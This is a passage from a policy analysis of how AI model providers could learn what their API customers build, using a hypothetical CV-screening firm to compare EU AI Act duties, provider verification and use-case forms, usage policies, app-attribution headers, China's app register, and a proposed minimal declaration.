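Suppose a model gives unfairly low scores to applicants who have taken career breaks, and 12 firms in eight countries sell screening products built on it. Each firm might investigate and report to its national authority, but none would have to tell the model provider or the other firms. National authorities have to notify the Commission of every serious incident, so the Commission might notice the pattern before the model provider did, if the firms named the model in their reports.

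In practice, the firms would probably contact the model provider, because they could not fix the model themselves. But Schnurr points out that Article 73 does not require companies in the chain to help each other investigate. He recommends that information also flow upstream, so that suppliers hear about incidents their products caused or influenced. An earlier CERRE paper, *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality* (2025) by Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche, discusses new institutions for sharing information about incidents more widely. Schnurr suggests an industry database like those in aviation and cybersecurity, with protection for trade secrets.

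There are good reasons not to require every integrator to report to its model provider. Some model providers sell their own applications, so an integrator could be giving its plans to a future competitor. Small firms would have another form to fill in, and model providers would receive thousands of reports about problems they couldn't solve.

The case for such a duty is much stronger when the model is at fault. A model's bias against people with career breaks, for example, could also be affecting applicants to hundreds of other employers, whereas the model provider could do little about a cut-off score that the software firm had set too high. A narrower duty could cover only incidents in which the firm suspected that the model was at fault.

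Article 27 requires some deployers to assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before they first use it. They must describe the process in which they will use the system, how often they will use it, who it could harm, and how people will oversee it. This assessment would be a very good source on what happens to the system's output. For a CV-screening product, it should show whether a recruiter reads the low-scoring applications.

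The haulage company would not have to write a fundamental rights impact assessment, because for recruitment systems that duty covers only public bodies and private organisations that provide public services. A city council that bought the same product would have to do the assessment, but it would send the results to the market surveillance authority, not to the software firm or the model provider.

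### What the public database contains

Article 49 requires the software firm to register itself and its product in an EU database before putting the product on the market. Anyone, including the model provider, can read most of this database. The entries for law enforcement, migration and border control are in a restricted section.

Annex VIII requires the firm to enter information including its name and contact details, the product's trade name and intended purpose, a short description of the data the product uses and how it works, the countries where it is available, and its instructions for use.

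There is no field for the name of the underlying model or its developer. The CV firm could mention the model when describing how the product works, but it doesn't have to. The firm must also upload its declaration that the product complies with the Act, but the declaration doesn't have to include the model's name either.

The technical documentation is more informative. It has to cover how the firm used any pre-trained systems from other companies, so it should identify the model or at least describe it. The authorities can ask for this file, but it isn't public. Since firms assess the compliance of their own recruitment systems, no outside inspector would routinely read it.

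Private-sector deployers do not have to register, so the haulage company would not appear in the database. A city council would appear, because public authorities must register their use of high-risk systems, and its entry would include a summary of its fundamental rights assessment. Public authorities also cannot use a high-risk system that its provider has failed to register, which gives firms that sell to them a good reason to register.

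A company also has to register a system that falls under Annex III but it considers exempt. For example, another firm might sell a tool that only copies job titles and dates from CVs into a spreadsheet, and argue that this is a narrow procedural task. It would still have to enter the tool's name and purpose, and which of the exemption's conditions it relied on.

The Omnibus kept this requirement but shortened the form. Companies no longer have to summarise why they think their system is exempt or list the countries where it is available. They still have to write down their reasoning before launch and show it to a national authority on request. The public can therefore see that a company has claimed an exemption, but has much less information to judge the claim by.

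The database could also reveal tools that companies build for themselves. If the haulage company built its own screening tool, it would still be putting a high-risk system into service under its own name, so it would be the tool's provider and would have to register it. Companies may not realise that this applies even to a tool that two employees built in a week.

The database would also help distinguish the CV product from others that send similar requests. The university's bias test would not need an entry if the university developed it solely for research. The coaching service probably would not need one either, because it advises jobseekers and does not select them.

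### What some model providers have to find out for themselves

Article 55 applies only to models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations. The CV firm's small model might fall below that threshold.

The provider of such a model must assess and reduce systemic risks across the EU, including those that come from how people use the model. It must also track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office. The provider therefore has a duty to learn about certain uses, but its customers have no duty to tell it about them.

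The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) gives more detail, and model providers that sign it can rely on it to show that they comply with Articles 53 and 55. Its transparency chapter mostly concerns what signatories tell their customers and the authorities. Under its safety and security chapter, which covers models with systemic risk, signatories are expected to monitor those models after release.

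This monitoring should gather information about a model's capabilities and effects. The methods the Code suggests include collecting user feedback, watching public forums, analysing logs in ways that protect privacy, and recording breaches of the provider's usage rules. Signatories should also make it easy for integrators and users to report serious incidents to them, but the Code does not oblige integrators that have not signed it to report them.

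Nothing in this list amounts to a register of customers' products. The Code also concentrates on very large dangers. Signatories must always consider four risks: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over AI; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights, but a provider could reasonably spend most of its effort on the four. It might then know far more about the few customers who ask about pathogens than about the many who screen job applicants.

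### When the duties begin

The duties on model providers in Articles 53 and 55 already apply, and Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* confirms that the Omnibus did not postpone them. Most duties concerning Annex III systems, including those in Articles 25, 26 and 27, now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026.

The postponement does not cover Articles 49, 72 and 73, on the database, monitoring and serious incidents, so on a literal reading they have applied since August 2026. But they depend on Article 6, which defines high-risk systems, and the Omnibus did postpone Article 6 for Annex III systems. An authority therefore probably could not enforce these three articles against the CV firm before December 2027.

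Even then, older products may be exempt. Under Article 111(2), the Act covers a high-risk system already on the market by that date only if its design later changes significantly. If the firm launched its product in 2026 and left the design alone, it would not have to register it. Products for public authorities have to comply by August 2030 whether or not their design changes.

Keeping the design unchanged may be difficult for a product that depends on someone else's model. API providers retire old models, so the CV firm would eventually have to move to a new one, which might score the same applicants differently. The Omnibus does not specify whether replacing the model counts as a significant change. A firm that wanted to avoid the Act would presumably argue that it had only updated a component.

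### What the CV firm's model provider would learn

Suppose it is 2028, all these duties apply to the CV product, and everyone complies. The Act would require someone to record part of the answer to each of the five questions about the firm's requests:

| Question | Where the Act requires a record | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| What task is the request? | The firm's technical documentation | Authorities, if they ask |
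| What application sent it? | Database entry, with the product's name and purpose | Anyone |
| Which organisation runs the application? | Database entry for the firm; none for private employers | Anyone |
| Who are the end users? | Instructions for use, which describe the intended users at most | Anyone |
| What happens to the output? | For public employers, a rights assessment | Authorities; the public sees a summary |

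The model provider would not automatically receive any of these records. It could search the database for its customers' names and find that the software firm sells a CV-screening product. That entry would be much better evidence about the application than a cluster title or a burst of requests, but it would not show that the product runs on this provider's model. The firm might use its account for something else, such as its own customer support.

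The search would also miss firms whose account names differ from their product names, and firms that buy access through a reseller. A firm that screens applicants only for employers outside the EU would generally have no reason to register.

The model provider might learn more if the CV firm asked for help under Article 25(4) or while investigating a serious incident. But the firm might never need to ask if the product worked well and the standard documents were good enough.

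The law would only indirectly help a model provider learn how the haulage company uses the scores. Article 26 requires the company to assign oversight to people with suitable training and authority, so the provider would have some reason to expect that a person was involved. But the provider still would not know how carefully that person checked the scores.

The company would also have to tell applicants that it uses a high-risk system to help decide who gets the job. A rejected applicant would therefore know which employer had used the product, but the model provider would have no right to be told the employer's name.

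## Other ways to make integrators declare their use

Even without a law, a model provider can require its customers to say what they have built, because it writes the contract for its API and can refuse access to anyone who won't answer. Several companies already collect some of this information, mostly to catch abuse and sometimes in exchange for publicity.

### Codes for end users

The optional user identifier is the smallest declaration an integrator can make. OpenAI recommends using a hashed username or email address, or a session ID for visitors who haven't logged in.

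Hashing may not hide an email address from the provider, because the same address always produces the same hash. A provider with a list of email addresses could hash them all and look for matches. The CV firm could prevent this by adding a secret value to each address before hashing it.

The firm's best reason to send identifiers is to protect its own access to the model. According to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, if an organisation's requests to GPT-5 repeatedly cross a high-risk threshold, OpenAI returns an error and emails a warning. If the requests continue, usually for more than seven days, OpenAI stops the organisation's access to the model. If the firm sends identifiers, OpenAI can block the end user responsible instead of the whole organisation.

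But the firm would have to choose its codes carefully. If it sent one code for the whole haulage company, one recruiter's misuse could get every colleague blocked, and OpenAI can't currently unblock an identifier. If an applicant's CV contained a hidden question about making a pathogen, the recruiter who uploaded it could also be blamed, because the identifier would point to them.

Some intermediaries can pass identifiers on to model providers. Vercel's *Safety identifiers* describes a setting in the company's gateway, which forwards requests to many companies' models. The gateway sends the identifier to OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta so that they can act against one user instead of a whole team.

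However, the code contains nothing about the product, so the recruiters' codes could stay the same if the CV firm added a payroll tool to the same account.

### Company checks and use-case forms

OpenAI asks some customers to prove who they are before they can use certain models or features. OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* lists what a business should be ready to provide, including its legal name, its address, a tax or registration number, and accurate information about its activities or intended use. OpenAI may compare these details with official records.

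Those records are good evidence that the CV firm exists but say little about what it sells, since a company register might describe its business only as "software development". A firm that fails the check keeps the access it already has, and OpenAI's instructions include no step for reporting a new product later.

OpenAI lets each individual verify only one account or organisation. A rule like this would make it much harder to run fraudulent accounts on the scale of the 24,000 that Anthropic reported in its distillation case, but only if the provider applied it to every account.

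AWS comes closer to asking what a customer has built. Customers normally have to complete a form before they first use Anthropic's models on Amazon Bedrock. AWS's *Request access to models* lists the fields as the company's name, website and industry, whether its users are internal, external or both, and its intended uses. The last field holds up to 8,192 characters, enough for the CV firm to describe the product, the recruiters and any rejection emails.

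The form could be especially valuable to Anthropic, which doesn't see Bedrock customers' prompts. Anthropic requires the form, so it presumably has access to the answers. If a firm buys Claude only through Bedrock, those answers may be the best description of the firm's product that Anthropic gets.

However, AWS grants access as soon as a customer successfully submits the form, so nobody has time to check the answers first. In a post on AWS's support forum, *Anthropic FTU form blocked despite verified IAM, Marketplace, Billing, and Bedrock service*, one customer reports an error message with instructions to send details of their use case to support. The message concerned the account's authorisation, so it is not evidence that anyone had read the form.

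The form also goes out of date. AWS requires it only once, and a form from an organisation's main account covers all its other accounts. If a bank completed it in 2025 for a chatbot that answers mortgage questions, another department could start screening job applicants with Claude a year later under the same form. Customers who reach the models through a different address, `bedrock-mantle`, don't need to complete it.

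In October 2025, AWS opened Bedrock's models to customers by default (AWS, *Amazon Bedrock simplifies access with automatic enablement of serverless foundation models*, 2025) and kept the form only for Anthropic's models.

### Promises about sensitive uses

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* contains extra rules for uses that can seriously affect someone's life, such as decisions about credit, housing or medical treatment. The employment category includes "screening, ranking, advancing, or rejecting candidates", so it covers the CV product.

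A qualified person with the authority to change the model's recommendation must meaningfully review it before anyone acts on it. The applicant must also learn that AI was involved, although nobody has to name Anthropic or Claude. The version of the product that emails rejections overnight would break the review requirement. So would a version that automatically invited high scorers to interview. Anthropic waives human review for some wholly favourable decisions, such as paying an insurance claim, but not for any decisions about jobs.

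These rules probably didn't apply to the CV firm until recently. Anthropic's earlier *Usage policy update* limited them to output that reaches consumers and excluded dealings between businesses. The current policy covers anyone who uses Claude to make a high-risk recommendation. It took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, an outside summary of the terms.

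The rules have exclusions that would make them difficult to enforce from traffic alone. Internal summaries and analysis don't count if they aren't the final recommendation. A product that condensed each CV into five neutral lines might be exempt, but adding a score would bring it under the rules. Applying a fixed rule is also exempt if the model makes no judgement about the individual. The CV firm's cut-off at 50 is a fixed rule, but it depends on a score, which is a judgement.

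By accepting the policy, the CV firm promises to follow these rules if it screens candidates. It doesn't have to tell Anthropic that it screens them. Anthropic monitors use and can warn, limit or suspend customers that it suspects of a violation. But if the firm removed the review step next year, it would break its promise without changing any of its requests.

Customers have more reason to explain how they use a model when they get something in return. Anthropic lets some security and life-science customers apply for adjusted safeguards, because its normal ones might block legitimate work. This incentive would not work for recruitment tools, because the model will score CVs without the firm explaining its use.

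### Headers that name the app

OpenRouter instead offers publicity to developers who identify their apps. A developer can give the app's web address in a header, a short field sent with the request, and its title and category in other headers. According to OpenRouter's *App Attribution*, apps that send a web address this way can appear in public rankings by token use and on the pages of the models they use most.

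This is unusually useful for application inference because it publicly links a named app to a named model. Anyone who found the CV firm's website address in the rankings could also visit the site and read what the product does.

Developers can easily fake this information, though, since OpenRouter describes no check that they own the address. The categories also reflect the apps OpenRouter expects to attract, such as coding tools, writing assistants and games. None is for recruitment, and OpenRouter silently ignores any category that isn't on its list.

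Developers send the headers with each request, so they can update the app's title at any time. But new categories are added to the old ones instead of replacing them, so a writing assistant that turned into a CV screener might still appear as a writing assistant.

The CV firm may prefer to stay out of the rankings anyway. It sells to employers, who are unlikely to choose recruitment software from a list of popular apps, and its rivals could see from the token counts how fast it was growing.

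### China's public register

China requires many developers to register apps that use another company's model. A company that offers a generative AI service capable of influencing public opinion or mobilising people must file it with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. If an app directly calls a model that another company has already filed, for example through an API, the app's developer registers it with the regulator's local office.

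Local offices registered 224 apps and features in September and October 2026, bringing the total to 955, according to the latest notice from the Cyberspace Administration, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (20 November 2026). The total was 435 at the end of 2025, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026), so it more than doubled in ten months.

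The register probably still contains only a small fraction of what Chinese developers have built. By the end of October, companies had filed 1,245 generative AI services, more than the number of registered apps built on them, even though one model can support thousands of products.

Local offices publish their own updates too. Beijing's had registered 352 services by 19 November, including 106 new ones, as Jiemian's *北京市新增106款已完成登记的生成式人工智能服务* (2026) reported.

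Once an app is live, its developer must show which filed or registered service it uses, including the model's name and its filing or launch number, either prominently in the app or on the product's details page. Anyone who opens the app can find out what it runs on, which the EU's database won't necessarily include. The developer doesn't have to notify the model provider, but the provider can search for its model's name. It would still have to work out which account belonged to the app.

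The CV firm might not have to register in China. The *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (2023), the rules behind the register, cover services for the public in mainland China and exempt organisations that develop or use AI without offering it to the public. The Guangzhou Industry and Information Technology Bureau's guide, *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, also limits registration to public services that could influence opinion or mobilise people.

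The firm could argue that only recruiters use its product and that a private score hardly affects public opinion. But selling to businesses does not automatically exempt a firm, according to a legal analysis by Xie and Zhao (2023), *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析*. The coaching service seems closer to what the rules cover because any jobseeker can use it, although nobody is denied a job because of a low score from a coach. China's register is therefore a better source on apps that talk to the public than on apps that make decisions about people.

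California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, impose duties on companies that develop the most powerful models. Neither law requires a firm that only calls such a model through an API to register its product or describe it to anyone.

### Identifiers for agents and duties in contracts

*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) considers agent identifiers and activity logs, among other ways to find out who uses AI agents, and where, why and how they use them.

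An agent identifier would show outsiders that they are dealing with an AI agent, and could link to details such as who runs it. If the CV firm's agent emailed an applicant's former employer to ask for a reference, that employer could use the identifier to see which product had sent the email and whom to contact if something was wrong. The model provider's user identifier can't do this, because only the provider receives it.

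An activity log records an agent's inputs and outputs in varying detail. The CV firm's log could also include what happened after the model had finished, which the model provider's telemetry would not show. For example, it could record when a recruiter opened an application and approved a rejection. If a log showed one recruiter approving 212 rejections in 40 seconds, an auditor would have good reason to doubt that anyone had read the applications.

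The provider would need permission to see such a log, or at least a summary of it. Chan and colleagues recognise that these measures could threaten privacy and concentrate power in the companies that receive the information. They would also be harder to enforce on people who run agents on their own computers.

Contracts could be a quicker solution. A clause like the one Orrick recommends for fine-tuning could require every integrator to state its product's purpose and sector, and to report important changes within, say, 30 days.

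The difficulty would be deciding which changes count. The CV firm might edit its system prompt every week, and nobody would want a report each time. A sensible clause would cover changes to how the system affects people, such as moving into a new sector, scoring a new group of people or removing a human review. The firm should have to report adding `send_rejection` but not rewording its instructions.

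If an account suddenly offered the model new tools, the provider could send the customer an automated message asking whether they had launched something. Most firms would find it easier to answer than to remember a disclosure clause they had agreed to two years earlier.

If only one provider added a contract clause requiring integrators to declare their use, it might lose customers to competitors that did not. It would also have little commercial reason to suspend a paying customer for declaring late. Resellers would need to put the same clause in their own contracts, or the duty to declare would not extend to their customers.

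### A minimal declaration for the CV firm

A useful declaration could fit on half a page. Here is one that the CV firm might submit when it launches its product:

```
Product:          (name and web address)
Account:          (the workspace that sends its requests)
Purpose:          Score job applications against a job description
Sector:           Recruitment
Used by:          Recruiters at employers that buy the product
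People affected:  Job applicants
Use of output:    Ranked list; rejection emails
Human review:     A recruiter approves each rejection
Countries:        Ireland, Germany
Volume:           About 20,000 applications a month
Last confirmed:   1 December 2026
```

The workspace is the most important detail for the model provider, because it connects a product to its traffic. The firm doesn't have to name its customers or explain how it calculates a score.

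The provider could then compare the declaration with its telemetry. This is an easier job than working out the product from nothing, because the provider knows what to look for. Some differences would be worth asking about, but each could have an innocent explanation:

| Declaration | Traffic that doesn't seem to fit | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The workspace serves one product, for recruitment | A second system prompt for writing sales emails | The firm's own sales team borrowed the key |
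| A recruiter approves each rejection | The model calls the scoring and rejection tools in the same response | The firm's software holds the emails until someone approves them |
| Employers are in Ireland and Germany | Hundreds of vacancies in Ohio | A German employer is hiring for its American office |
| About 20,000 applications a month | 80,000 requests a month | The product now checks each CV in four steps |

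The provider should therefore ask the integrator about a mismatch before imposing a penalty. The provider could do much of the checking without reading a CV. The first two checks need only the system prompts and tool calls, and the last needs only request metadata.

A declaration that passes every check could still be wrong, because the firm's own software can send rejections without involving the model. To learn more about recruiters' review of applications, the provider could ask for a number from the firm's log, such as the share of low-scoring applications that recruiters opened. The firm might not collect this number yet, but it could collect it much more easily than the model provider could.

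### Objections from customers and providers

Trade secrets are a serious concern when a model provider competes with its own customers. But a firm that buys directly from the provider probably gives away little more by declaring its use. The provider already receives the firm's system prompts and tool definitions, which reveal much more about how a product works than the word "recruitment" does, and the firm's website probably reveals most of the rest. The concern is stronger for products that haven't launched, and for firms that use Bedrock or have a zero data retention agreement, since they may have chosen those arrangements to keep their plans private.

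The provider could let firms wait until launch to declare their use, and allow only its safety staff to read the declarations. But customers can't easily check who reads them. An independent body could instead hold the full declarations and tell the provider only which accounts have high-risk uses. This would protect secrets better, but the provider would lack the details it needs to check for contradictions.

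Data protection causes fewer problems for the declaration than for the checks. The sample declaration describes a company and contains no applicant's details. User identifiers and activity logs are more sensitive, because the CV firm can link them to individual recruiters and applicants. The provider may also lack the right to analyse CVs for its own purposes when the firm sent them only for scoring. It could reduce the problem by checking system prompts and tool definitions, and by keeping counts instead of text. To search the CVs themselves, it would need a clear legal basis, and applicants should be able to find out about the search.

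Small firms would have to spend time on another form. If 10,000 customers each took 15 minutes, they would spend 2,500 hours in total, and the provider would need more than 800 hours to read the forms at five minutes each. But the provider could first ask only whether a customer's product scores, ranks or makes decisions about people. If only 200 customers answered yes and completed the rest of the form, reading their forms would take about 17 hours. Firms in the EU could reuse much of what they will have to write for the AI Act's database.

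Some firms will lie, and declarations are least useful for finding them, as the base-rate example showed. The provider's own rules could encourage lying. If Anthropic asked the CV firm whether a person reviews each decision, truthfully answering "no" would mean admitting that it was breaking the usage policy, so the firm might write "yes" and hope nobody checked. A provider could get more honest answers by giving firms time to fix problems they report themselves, and by suspending only those that lie or refuse to change.

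However, most firms have no motive to lie. Many would forget to update the form, and a yearly reminder would fix much of that. A false answer, unlike no answer, also gives the provider a clear reason to end the contract if the truth comes out.

The provider may have its own reason not to ask, because once the CV firm has declared that nobody reviews its rejections, the provider can't easily claim ignorance if a rejected applicant sues. Schnurr's proposed exception for suppliers that ban high-risk uses would make asking riskier, since a supplier could lose the exception by knowing too much about how its customers use the model.

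This is a better argument for changing the liability rules than for staying ignorant. A provider that doesn't know its model is screening job applicants can't warn employers when it discovers that the model is biased against people with career breaks. Lawmakers could specify that receiving or checking a declaration doesn't by itself make a provider liable. Under a similar rule in the EU's Digital Services Act, websites that host other people's content don't lose their legal protection merely because they voluntarily look for illegal material. They still have to act on what they find, and a model provider that learns of an unlawful use should have to do the same.
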